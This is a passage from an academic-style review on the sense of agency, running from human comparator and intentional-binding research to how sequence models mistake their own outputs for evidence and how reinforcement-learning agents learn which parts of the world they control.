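Newer evidence gives some support to separating movements from their effects. In *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2025) had 40 people play a virtual game in which they swung a ball on a rope at a target. On each trial, participants made two throws and chose the one they felt more control over. For one of the throws, the researchers had altered how either the throwing movement or the ball's path appeared. Participants also rated their confidence, which showed how well they could tell their correct choices from their mistakes. On average, they did this about equally well for movements and ball paths. However, people who were good at one were not especially good at the other, and brain activity differed between the two conditions. Both of these findings came from exploratory analyses,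 and the researchers interpret them cautiously.

### What people report when feedback changes

Researchers usually study agency by altering what people see of their own actions and asking them about it. The answers are judgements, which may differ from the more basic feeling of being the one who acts. *How aging shapes our sense of agency* explains that questionnaires and ratings mainly measure judgements, and that researchers can measure the feeling only indirectly.

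In an experiment by Daprati and colleagues, participants moved a hand they couldn't see directly while watching a video of either that hand or an experimenter's. They made most of their mistakes about whose hand it was when the experimenter made the same movement as they did, as the comparator theory predicts. People with schizophrenia made more mistakes than healthy people, and those with delusions of control or hallucinated voices made the most.

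Other results fit less well. Fourneret and Jeannerod asked people to draw a straight line with a hidden hand while watching the line on a screen. The computer tilted the line, so the hand had to veer the other way to keep it straight. People corrected for tilts of 5 and 10 degrees without being able to report them, and noticed only tilts of 15 degrees or more. In a similar experiment by Farrer and colleagues, when the view of their movement was off by 25 degrees, people still judged it accurate on 21.9% of trials. The motor system must have registered the smaller tilts to correct for them, but people still felt that the movements were theirs. Blakemore and colleagues propose that people remain unaware of such mismatches as long as they achieve what they set out to do.

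Success might matter more than prediction in making people feel that they caused something. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments, each with 16 people, designed to distinguish the effects of the two. Participants used a hidden pen to aim an invisible cursor at a target, which turned green for a hit and red for a miss, though sometimes the researchers showed the wrong colour. On some trials, participants rated how responsible they felt for the colour, from 0 (no control) to 100 (full control). If agency depends on a prediction from the motor command, people who have just missed should feel more responsible for red than for green, whereas if it depends on the goal, they should feel more responsible for green whether they hit or missed.

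The ratings depended mainly on the goal. In the second experiment, for misses of up to 40 pixels, the estimated effect was 19.25 for the goal and 0.62 for agreement between colour and movement. For misses of 80 to 120 pixels, the estimates were 19.21 and 6.85, respectively.

Participants missed on about 70% of trials, however, so their motor predictions may have been too rough to distinguish hits from misses. Schreiner and colleagues reply that such rough predictions would be a poor basis for agency. They acknowledge that people may simply like to take credit for success, and that their design cannot rule this out. They also asked about the colour of the target, an external event, so the results provide little evidence about the sense of having moved the pen.

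When people can see their movements, they seem to judge their control more by those movements than by the results. In a computer game designed by Metcalfe and Greene, players moved a visible cursor towards falling targets. The researchers sometimes made the cursor move erratically or gave players credit for targets they hadn't touched. In those conditions, players' ratings of control depended more on how well the cursor followed their hand than on how many targets they appeared to hit.

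### Inference and the weighing of evidence

Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed in 1999 that people infer agency after the fact, as they would any other cause. People conclude that they caused an action if they thought of it beforehand, if the action matches the thought, and if nothing else seems to have caused it. In their experiment, prompting people with a relevant thought just before a movement led them to feel responsible for movements they had not made. Later experiments produced a similar sense of agency over another person's movements. A comparator that relies on a person's own motor commands cannot explain this, because the person issued no commands for those movements. Inference doesn't explain Desmurget's patients either, since they reported moving when there was no movement to explain.

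Matthis Synofzik, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen combined the two ideas in 2008. In their two-step account, the comparison of prediction with feedback contributes to a feeling of agency. The brain then combines this feeling with context and beliefs to form a judgement, as *The Forward Model* describes. Someone whose cursor jumps sideways may feel that they didn't move it, but judge that they did because they know the mouse is faulty. In this account, the weight of each cue can also vary with the situation.

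Carruthers thinks this flexibility may make the weighting account impossible to refute, because it isn't clear what would count against it, though he admits that the comparator theory needs a new adjustment for each result that doesn't fit. *Commentary on Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen* (2009) adds that the weighting account is too vague to explain thought insertion.

Moore and Fletcher offer a rule for setting the weights, which they take from research on perception. The brain should trust each cue in proportion to its reliability, measured as the inverse of its variance. For two cues with estimates s₁ and s₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the weight of the first is

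w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²),

and w₂ = 1 − w₁. The combined estimate is

ŝ = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂.

Suppose motor signals have a variance of 1 and outside circumstances a variance of 4. Their reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, which sum to 1.25, so the weights are 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If the motor signals indicate a control rating of 9 out of 10 and the circumstances indicate 4, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. Its variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, lower than that of either cue alone. If the motor signals became as noisy as the circumstances, the weights would be equal and the estimate would fall to 6.5.

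Moore and Fletcher's full version also includes prior expectations. If A stands for "I did it", m for the motor evidence and c for the circumstances, then

p(A | m, c) ∝ p(m | A) × p(c | A) × p(A).

Multiplying the two kinds of evidence assumes they are independent given A, which may not hold in every situation or for every group of patients.

The rule partly answers Carruthers's worry, because an experimenter could work out the weights in advance by measuring the reliability of each cue separately. Ernst and Banks did this for vision and touch. When they added noise to what people saw, people relied more on touch to judge an object's size. In 2012, Moore and Fletcher still described the evidence for agency as indirect and recommended the same kind of test. The rule also suggests another explanation for delusions of control. If a patient's motor predictions are unreliable, other cues will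 carry more weight, and the patient may be more easily misled about who is acting. Voss and colleagues found that people with schizophrenia relied more on inference after the event, while healthy volunteers relied more on prediction.

### Intentional binding

Much of the evidence for weighting comes from an indirect measure of the sense of agency, in which people judge when events happened. In 2002, Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras had people press a key while watching a clock hand. A tone followed 250 milliseconds later. In separate blocks of trials, participants judged when they had pressed the key or when they had heard the tone. Compared with presses and tones that occurred alone, the press seemed later and the tone earlier, so the interval between them seemed shorter. The researchers called this effect intentional binding, and many others have used it to study agency.

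Binding can arise from prediction or from what happens afterwards. Moore and Haggard varied how often a key press produced a tone. When a tone was likely, the press seemed later even on trials without one, so expectation alone was enough to cause the shift. When a tone was less likely, the press seemed later only if the tone came. In another experiment, Moore, Wegner and Haggard gave people advance cues about the tone. The cues affected binding more when the movement was involuntary, as the weighting rule predicts for weak motor signals.

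It is less clear that binding depends on intention. In the original study, a magnetic pulse to the brain sometimes made the finger twitch and set off the tone. Those twitches did not produce the binding that voluntary presses did, which suggests that voluntary action matters. But Desantis and colleagues found that binding was stronger when people believed that they, rather than someone else, had caused the tone. Binding also occurs when people watch another person act, although a 2022 meta-analysis by Zapparoli and colleagues found that it was weaker than for people's own actions. Observers issue no motor command and intend no action, so at least part of the effect may come from seeing one event as the cause of another, whoever acts.

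There are other reasons for caution. Schreiner and colleagues note that binding often correlates only weakly with people's explicit ratings. Christensen and Grünbaum see too little evidence that the signals behind binding also lead people to judge a movement as voluntary.

### Why a match may not be enough

A comparator detects whether an input was expected, which is different from detecting what caused it. Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius (2019), in *A match does not make a sense*, use this difference to argue that a match cannot produce a sense of agency by itself. They take the sense of agency to have the content "my action *a* caused event *e*". In their notation, this requires both mine(*a*) and cause(*a*, *e*), while a match provides only

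equal(prediction, observation).

Suppose someone presses a dead light switch just as a timer turns on the lamp. The lamp lights up as predicted, but the press didn't cause it. The person may well believe that they turned it on, but the comparator only detects that the outcome matched the prediction. To reach that belief, the person also has to infer from the match that they caused the outcome.

A comparator might not represent that the two signals are equal. It could sort inputs into two groups without having a concept of either, as an industrial machine can sort nuts and bolts into separate bins. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues apply this point to a robot that turned down sounds from its own motors when it could predict them. The robot may have sorted the sounds without any notion of "self" or "other", or its designers may have built the labels in. To have a sense of agency, it would also have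 to infer from the match that its own action had caused the sound.

A defender of the comparator theory can reply that nobody meant the match to be sufficient on its own. Adults can already reason about causes, so a match may prompt them to infer that they caused the event. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues accept this as a reading of the theory but object that researchers have credited robots with a sense of agency on the basis of matching alone. Young infants may also lack an adult's other abilities.

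*An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025) responds differently. It accepts that successful prediction is not enough for a sense of agency, and adds the effort of overcoming prediction errors over time. On this view, a person crossing unsteady rocks gets a sense of agency from repeatedly slipping off course and correcting. The paper extends the idea to thinking, since a train of thought can also go off course. Effort may well be part of what acting feels like, but a decrease in prediction error is still a relation between predictions and inputs, so the objection about causes seems to apply here too.

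The argument also depends on its definition of the sense of agency. *From action intentions to action effects* describes agency as an experience that people rarely notice until something goes wrong. If agency is only a faint feeling with no content about causes, a match could perhaps produce it without any inference. Even then, there is a problem that Christensen and Grünbaum raise about using dampened sensations to study agency. A better match leaves a weaker signal, so it is unclear how it could produce a stronger feeling.

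Zaadnoordijk and colleagues suggest looking for signs that an infant has learned a causal relation. In a standard experiment, researchers tie a ribbon from a baby's limb to a hanging mobile, and the baby starts to move more. Computer simulations produced the same increase with a simple mechanism, which casts doubt on many psychologists' conclusion that babies understand that they are moving the mobile. The baby's reaction when researchers disconnect the ribbon is more informative, because a baby who expects to move the mobile should be surprised and try harder. In a study of infants aged 3 to 4.5 months, the group whose brain activity indicated surprise at the disconnection also moved more for a while before slowing down. Ideally, such infants would also be surprised if the mobile moved when they had done nothing, but Zaadnoordijk and colleagues suspect that this may be too advanced for babies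 so young.

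## Why a system's own outputs are not evidence about the world

People sometimes mistake an outside event for their own action. A learned system can make the opposite mistake and treat its own action as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this happens in a sequence model, which predicts the next item in a series from the items before it.

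Suppose engineers train such a model on records of an expert's actions and what the expert observed after each one, so the model learns to predict what the expert will do next. The engineers then let the model act by carrying out its own predictions, which is much the same way language models write. This causes trouble because the expert often knew something that isn't in the records.

### The prize and the frog

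One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, which is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The expert knows θ and always opens the right box. If a is the box that the expert opens, then

P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise.

The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not θ. The expert opened box 1 in half of them and box 2 in the other half, and found a prize every time. This is enough to predict the expert. When the expert opens box 1, a model should predict a prize with probability 1, because the expert knew where it was.

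Now the model has to choose for itself. It doesn't know θ, so it gives each box a probability of ½ and picks one at random, say box 1. If it conditions on this choice, which means updating on it as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

To predict what is in box 1, the model adds up the two places where the prize could be, each weighted by its probability:

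P(prize | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

Box 2 would have led to the same certainty. The model expects a prize whichever box it picks, and half the time it finds a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. A random pick carries no information about where the prize is, so the model should have left the probability of each location at ½:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

### Seeing and doing

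The "do" in the last formula is the do-operator, which marks a value that someone set rather than observed. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates it with a farmer's sprinkler. If the sprinkler usually runs in the dry season, a farmer who sees it running can infer something about the time of year. The farmer learns nothing about the time of year by turning it on, although doing so still makes the pavement slippery.

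The same difference appears in the formulas for the boxes. Let o be what the model finds in the box it opened. With conditioning, the updated belief about θ is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

and with an intervention it is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The missing factor, P(a | θ), is the probability that the expert would open this box given the prize's location, θ. The model chose its box without access to θ, so its choice was equally likely wherever the prize was. Multiplying the probability of every location by the same number leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so the factor cancels.

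The action remains in the last factor because a frog is informative only to someone who knows which box it came from. A system can therefore learn about the world from the effects of its choices, but not from the choices themselves.

Dropping the factor is correct only if the prize was in place before the choice. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the choice would determine the location, and a probability of 1 would be right. The expert's records would look the same in both cases, so a model can't work out the right update from them without information about whether the prize's location caused the expert's choice or the choice caused the location.

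One might hope that experience would soon correct the delusion. Ortega and colleagues tested this with a simulated slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Its belief that arm 3 is the best started at 0.2. Conditioning on the pull gives

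(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.03 / 0.09 ≈ 0.33,

while treating the pull as an intervention gives

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.05 / 0.65 ≈ 0.08.

So the deluded model rates arm 3 higher after losing on it than before. In two of three sample runs with conditioning, the model settled on a wrong arm. In one of them, it pulled arm 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won five times. In all three runs with interventions, the model was mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

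### When the distinction makes no difference

If the model can see θ, the two calculations agree, because its own choice adds no information. They also agree if no hidden factor influenced the expert. For example, if the expert opened boxes at random, the recorded choices would not help predict the prize. Otherwise, the error shrinks as the inputs become more informative. A model that learns to drive from recordings may make only a small error if the camera showed nearly everything the driver reacted to.

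Language is a harder case, because people write from knowledge and intentions that they don't put on the page. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it was, so a name in the training text was good evidence of who wrote the paper. The model's guess looks the same as a name written by someone who knew, so the model continues as if Maxwell had written the paper.

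The argument also assumes that the model still has everything that influenced its earlier choice and has already drawn every conclusion from it, which is often untrue of real systems. A model that writes down the result of a long calculation has good reason to rely on that result later, and an agent that has lost the start of its context can learn from notes it made at the time. The model that guessed "Maxwell" had no such reason to trust its guess.

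### The comparison with efference copy

Ortega and colleagues compare their rule to the efference copy, and the comparison holds in one respect. In both cases, a system that doesn't know it caused an input itself draws a wrong conclusion from it.

The electric fish and the model should use knowledge of their own actions differently. The fish subtracts the predicted effect of its own pulse. A model that has opened a box should do nearly the reverse, ignoring the choice and learning from its effect. A copy of the motor command also gives the fish's sensory circuit information that its receptors don't supply, whereas the model already has the action in its record and lacks only the fact that it chose that action.

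### Teaching a model to discount its own choices

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that they call counterfactual teaching. The expert knows the hidden factor and the model doesn't. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every action the expert might take, then draws its own action from those probabilities and carries it out. The expert now reveals what it would have done in the same position, and the model receives a penalty of

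−log P(expert's action).

The trainer then discards the expert's action, so the only actions in the history are the model's own. For observations, the penalty depends on the probability the model gave to what happened. In the box game, a model trained this way opens box 1, finds a prize half the time and learns to predict ½. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises these penalties learns the probabilities that the do-operator gives.

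Such a model doesn't need a source marker. If actions always occupy the same places in the sequence, and the model always chose them during training, it can learn to give those places no weight as evidence without representing whose actions they were. It would presumably also ignore an expert's choice there, which would be a mistake. The model needs a marker when it and someone else can both produce the same kind of item in the same place. Language models are in this situation, as Ortega and colleagues point out, because nobody can tell in advance who will write which word. A language model would have to learn two versions of every token, one for text it reads and one for text it writes. The proof shows what a correct learner would do, but not whether any trained language model does it.

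The method also needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, so recordings aren't enough. If the model opens a different box from the one in the recording, the trainer can't continue that recording. Another recording that begins with the model's choice may come from a game where the prize is in a different box. More recordings don't help, because the hidden factor affected all of them. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described this as an open problem.

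Douglas and colleagues reduced the delusion without an expert by training the model on the results of its own actions. They used a padlock game with 15 switches, in which ten digits of the code were the same in every game and five were random. The experts always knew the code, so a small network that learned from their games treated its own last flips as evidence that the lock was about to open. The researchers let the network play, marked its unsuccessful games as failures and trained it on them. The gap between its predictions of success and the true chances fell from 1.39 to 0.18, on a measure that is zero when the two agree. The network opened the lock in 17% of games, compared with 16% before, so the training had mainly made its predictions less overconfident.

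Training a model on its own outputs doesn't always help. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text ends up in an ordinary training corpus, learning from it will only confirm the model's delusions. The padlock games were different because they recorded whether the lock opened.

### Do language models take their own words as evidence?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, came close to testing this directly. They asked the language model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer. In some trials its first answer was still visible, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx". The question and the network were the same, so seeing the answer gave the model no new information. When it received no advice, its confidence was almost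 exactly right if the answer was hidden and 0.21 too high on average if it was visible. When told that another model disagreed, it changed its answer in 85% of trials if the answer was hidden and 39% if it was visible.

One result counts against reading this as self-delusion. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed its answer about as often as when the visible answer was hidden (33% and 31%). A model that couldn't separate its own statements from others' would give both the same weight. A correct learner would discount its own and learn from the other model's. Gemma did the reverse, using the information about the source to favour its own answer, which Kumaran and colleagues interpret as a drive for self-consistency. The experiment varied the source named in the prompt, so it doesn't show that Gemma could recognise its own answers.

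Models also make more errors when their earlier answers contain errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total, adding a number from a list at each turn. They replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. The models weren't penalised for starting from a wrong total, but their accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of mistakes rose, even for very large models.

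The list and the instructions were in the context, so nothing about the task was hidden. If the model was inferring something from its mistakes, it may have been that whoever was writing was careless. A stranger who has made many mistakes will probably make more, but that is a poor reason for a model to add to its own. Douglas and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a model takes its own first move as evidence that the player is weak. However, Sinha and colleagues didn't present the same mistakes as someone else's, so the models may simply copy any pattern of errors in their context.

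*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) did make that comparison, by placing the same error either in the user's message or in a prefilled part of the model's own turn. The 14 models that don't reason before answering reached the right answer 64.5% less often, on average, when the error was in their own turn. At that ratio, a model that recovered from 60% of the user's errors would recover from about 21% of its own. This agrees with the result of Chen and colleagues, whose models rejected a false claim more often once it appeared under a different label. But in Tsui's experiment the model continues its own message in one case and begins a new one in the other, so the role label isn't the only possible cause. The effect was also much less evident with genuine mistakes. When Tsui presented models' real errors to them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

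The evidence from longer conversations is weaker. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that performance dropped by 39% on average when users revealed a task over several turns, partly because models relied too heavily on their own premature answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing a chatbot's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often kept or improved the quality of its next reply. In one conversation, a model asked to plot data with a different method introduced a bug by carrying over a setting from its earlier code. But in most of the tests, the earlier replies came from the original conversations and not from the model being tested, so the results may only show that long text distracts models, whoever wrote it.

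Some developers now remove a model's suspect replies from the conversation. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes a program that detects when earlier replies have misled a model, discards them and reconstructs the request from the user's messages. This goes further than the do-operator, which stops treating an action as evidence but still uses it to interpret what came next. But a user's messages can depend on the model's replies. In Huang and colleagues' data, one user asked for references and then complained that "the second one is not working", and nobody could tell which reference that was without the model's reply.

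Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, seem largely free of these problems. Tsui found little or no gap in them. In Sinha and colleagues' test, the thinking versions of Qwen3 stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, which resembles the padlock remedy. That training may be the cause, but Sinha and colleagues suggest another, which is that the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns and the models work out each new turn without referring to their previous answers. Removing the history also helped the models that don't think first.

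Tsui reduced the gap in Llama-3.1-8B by 76% with 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Those examples came from other models, so a model can apparently learn to correct itself without training on its own outputs. G. and Lindsey find that models respond differently to their own text after post-training, but this doesn't show that they give it the right weight as evidence. None of these experiments repeats the padlock test on a large language model, which would mean measuring the model's false confidence before and after it trains on its own guesses and their outcomes.

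## How artificial agents learn which parts of the world they control

A system that stops treating its choices as evidence still has to learn from their effects, so it needs to know what its choices can affect. Researchers have studied this most closely in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn rewards.

*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent walking along a path beside a pond. Its camera shows the path, moving ducks, passers-by and changing light. The agent's actions change its position but don't affect the ducks. If the path had 10 positions and the ducks had 1,000 arrangements, an agent that treated every combination as a new situation would distinguish 10,000 situations, although it needs only the 10 positions to plan a walk.

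The researchers therefore split the state of the world into a controllable part, s, and an uncontrollable part, e. (They call these endogenous and exogenous.) If a is the action and a prime marks the next moment, then

P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(e′ | e).

The action appears only in the first factor, so the ducks move the same way whatever the agent does. That factor doesn't include the ducks, so they never obstruct the agent. The agent receives only an image, x, that depends on both parts of the world, and it has to learn an encoder, a function f that extracts s from x.

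This split differs from the one between reafference and exafference because it sorts features of the world rather than the causes of particular events. A jellyfish can control its tilt, so tilt would belong to s even when a wave had tipped the animal over. The formula does not allow such a wave, however, since nothing uncontrollable may change s. The controllable part also includes some things the agent cannot move. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, include an obstacle that blocks a robot arm, because it affects what the arm's actions do.

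### Predicting the action

Training an encoder to predict the next image would reward it for keeping track of the ducks. An inverse model avoids this by predicting the action instead. The agent sees an image, acts and sees another image. The encoder compresses both images, and a classifier uses the results to assign a probability to each possible action. Training then adjusts the encoder and the classifier together to reduce

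−log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊₁)).

The ducks don't help predict whether the agent stepped left or right, so the encoder can drop them without making the prediction worse. This works only if the agent ignored the ducks while collecting the data. If it had stopped whenever a duck came close, the duck would help predict the action, and the encoder would tend to keep it.

An encoder trained on single steps can also drop things that the agent controls. In *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information*, Islam, Tomar and colleagues (2023) point out that it can give the same representation to places two or more steps apart. Suppose an encoder labels the squares of a long corridor 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on. Away from the ends, a step to the right always moves the label forward by one (with 0 following 2), and a step to the left moves it back by one. The classifier can therefore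 name every action correctly, even though the encoder can't distinguish a square from those three, six or nine steps away.

Predicting the agent's first step from a later state exposes the mistake. If the agent leaves square 30 and reaches square 33 three steps later, its first step was to the right. If it reaches square 27, its first step was to the left. All three squares have the label 0, so the encoder has to distinguish them to predict the first step. Islam and colleagues give a similar example of a robot hand that reaches for a block. The positions of the hand's joints before and after a small movement reveal the action, so a one-step model doesn't need to represent the block. But when the later state shows the hand grasping the block, the encoder has to represent the block's position to predict the hand's first movement.

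### AC-State

Lamb and colleagues turned this idea into a method called AC-State. It takes two observations k steps apart and predicts only the first action in between, with k drawn at random from 1 to some maximum K. The encoder should minimise the average of

−log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ), k).

Many encoders can reach the minimum, even one that copies the whole image, including the ducks. AC-State therefore selects the one with the fewest distinct outputs. In practice, a neural network approximates this choice through added penalties on how much information passes through the encoder.

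Lamb and colleagues offer a proof that, with unlimited data, this procedure recovers the controllable state exactly. It relies on four main assumptions:

- There are finitely many controllable states and actions.
- An action taken in a given controllable state always leads to the same next one.
- The agent can get from any controllable state to any other within D steps, and K is at least D.
- While collecting data, the agent tries every action in every controllable state and ignores the uncontrollable part.

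The encoder needs to keep only the controllable state s, because the best possible prediction of the action depends on nothing else. It must keep all of s, because merging two different controllable states would make its predictions worse for some k.

In a test of AC-State, a real robot arm moved among nine positions in front of a television, flashing lights and people walking about. After six hours and 14,000 samples, the encoder identified the arm's position. A second network, trained to redraw the scene from the encoder's output, put the arm in the right place and left the television blank. A one-step inverse model merged three positions that were far apart, much like the squares in the corridor.

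In another test, each image showed nine mazes, each with an agent moving randomly, but the data included only one agent's actions. With 3,000 samples, AC-State tracked that agent almost perfectly and ignored the other eight. The researchers then made exploration harder by having a third of the actions send the agent back to the start. Random movement covered no more than a quarter of the maze. An agent that used AC-State's output to plan routes to rarely visited places covered all of it with 25,000 samples. This is good evidence that the agent used what the encoder had learned, because its plans depended on it.

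### Two loops that defeat the method

Two years later, in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found a gap in the second half of the proof. One of their counterexamples amounts to a junction with two loops. The agent chooses a loop at the junction and has no further choice until it returns. The long loop has two stops and takes three steps, while the short loop has one stop and takes two steps. No two places are more than three steps apart, so a K of 3 should be enough.

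After one step, the encoder must distinguish the first stop on the long loop from the stop on the short one. After two steps, the agent is either at the last stop on the long loop or back at the junction. After three, it is either back at the junction or starting a second trip. Predicting the first choice in these cases never requires the encoder to distinguish the long loop's last stop from the short loop's only stop, so AC-State can merge them. Looking four steps ahead would separate them. Levine and colleagues prove that if any number of steps can separate two states, 2D² + D steps are enough, which is 21 when D is 3.

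Sometimes no number of steps is enough. Suppose each loop has two stops and takes three steps to complete. One step after choosing a loop at the junction, the agent is at that loop's first stop. After two steps it is at the second stop, and after three it is back at the junction, where its position no longer reveals the choice. The encoder only needs to record which loop the agent is on, so it merges the two stops on each loop. This can happen whenever the dynamics are periodic, meaning that the agent can return to a place only at multiples of some fixed interval.

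The repair is to add a forward model that predicts the encoder's next output from its current output and the action:

−log P(f(xₜ₊₁) | f(xₜ), aₜ).

If both stops on a loop have the same label, that label is sometimes followed by itself and sometimes by the junction's label. The forward model cannot predict which, so training pushes the encoder to give the stops different labels. The model predicts labels and not images, so the forward loss gives the encoder no reason to record the ducks. The forward loss would be useless alone, because an encoder could make prediction trivial by giving everything the same label. Levine and colleagues prove that the two losses together recover a correct controllable state, provided K is large enough. On a periodic maze, AC-State succeeded in 1 of 20 training runs and the repaired method in 19. On the ordinary maze, both succeeded every time.

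The researchers call these failures edge cases. They disappear if the environment has even one place where the agent can stay put, and many environments do. Current systems often don't meet the other assumptions, which is a bigger concern. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) trains a model of its environment with a one-step inverse loss on continuous states and actions, and cites the proofs only as motivation. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses an inverse loss to divide a model's internal state into controllable and uncontrollable parts, and reports that this makes the model more robust than the usual inverse loss does.

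Keeping both the controllable and uncontrollable parts also helps because what an agent can't control may still matter to it. A small investor, for example, can't set share prices but has to follow them. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) separates the two kinds of variable so that an agent can exploit the uncontrollable ones. AC-State discards those variables, whereas the electric fish cancels its own contribution to what it senses so that it can detect outside events.

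### When the background moves with the action

An agent's actions and its surroundings can have a common cause. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, describe a hidden factor C that influences both the action, a, and a distractor, d, while only the action influences the controllable feature, s′:

a = C + noise, d = C + noise, s′ = a + noise.

If C has a variance of 1, the first two noise terms each have a variance of 0.1, and the last has a variance of 1, then the action's correlation with the distractor is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, and its correlation with the feature it affects is √(1.1/2.1) ≈ 0.72. A method that selects whatever correlates most strongly with the action would therefore choose the distractor.

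The remedy is to apply the do-operator physically by having the agent choose its actions at random, so that C no longer influences them and the correlation with the distractor disappears. The method compares 80 runs under a patterned policy with 80 under random actions and keeps only the sensor readings that behaved differently between the two. In 11 of 12 simulated settings, agents trained on these readings did as well as agents given the correct list. In the hardest version of a running task, they scored 436 on average, compared with 472 for agents given the correct list and 63 for agents that received every reading. The method needs an agent that can safely act at random for a while, which is easier to arrange in simulation than on a robot.

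### Empowerment

Another line of research asks how much an agent can influence. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as

max I(A; O), where I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A).

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about the later observation, O, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action, A, is known. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If every action has one definite result, H(O | A) is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can produce.

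An agent in a maze might be able to move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. On an open square, these five actions lead to five different places, so the agent's empowerment over one step is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so the agent can reach only three places and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In a sealed cell, every action leaves the agent in the same place, so its empowerment is zero. Empowerment includes only effects the agent can sense, so if the agent on the open square could detect only whether it had moved, its empowerment would be 1 bit.

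Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, show why empowerment is defined as a maximum over ways of choosing actions. Suppose 99 of 100 actions have the same result and the other has a different one. An agent that chooses evenly among the actions conveys only about 0.08 bits, because the unusual result is rare. Producing each result half the time would convey 1 bit, which correctly reflects that the agent has two options.

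Empowerment is defined by what happens when the agent intervenes, so coincidences don't count. If a timer turns on a lamp whether or not anyone presses a disconnected switch, pressing the switch carries no information about the lamp's state. But as Liu and colleagues note, empowerment is one number for the whole observation and doesn't identify which features the agent affects. It also measures what the agent could do, so it cannot show whether the agent caused a particular event.

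### Inferring actions from video

The internet holds a vast amount of video of people and machines acting, nearly all without a record of the actions. Latent action models try to recover them. An inverse model compares two successive frames, o and o′, and produces a short code, z, for what changed. A forward model receives the first frame and the code, and tries to reproduce the second:

z = inverse(o, o′), ô′ = forward(o, z), loss = ‖o′ − ô′‖².

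Developers hope that the action is the most compact description of the change between two frames, so that the code z will come to represent it. That can work for a robot arm against a still background. But if a duck takes off between the frames, the forward model, which predicts the second frame, can get that information only from z. *Segment to Focus* (2026) explains that training therefore pushes z to include outside motion.

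Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that, in a simplified linear model, the best code always carries some of this outside information. They also tested a trained system on pairs of videos in which different-looking robots made the same movement. They computed the code from the first robot's starting frame and the second robot's final frame, then gave the forward model that code and the first robot's starting frame. A code for the movement alone should have produced the first robot in its new position, but the output looked like the second robot. Accuracy was 7.3 decibels lower than for ordinary reconstructions when the output was compared with the first robot's real next frame, but only 1.9 decibels lower when it was compared with the second robot's.

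A few action labels help a great deal. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, trained latent action models on videos of simulated bodies with moving backgrounds, a shaking camera and changing colours. Labelling 2.5% of the data with the true actions during this training improved the resulting agents' performance 4.2-fold on average, to almost half of what full labels allowed. Lee and colleagues show that labels work by making the model's code for an action more consistent when the background changes. Estimates of motion in the image and paired views of the same action can have the same effect.

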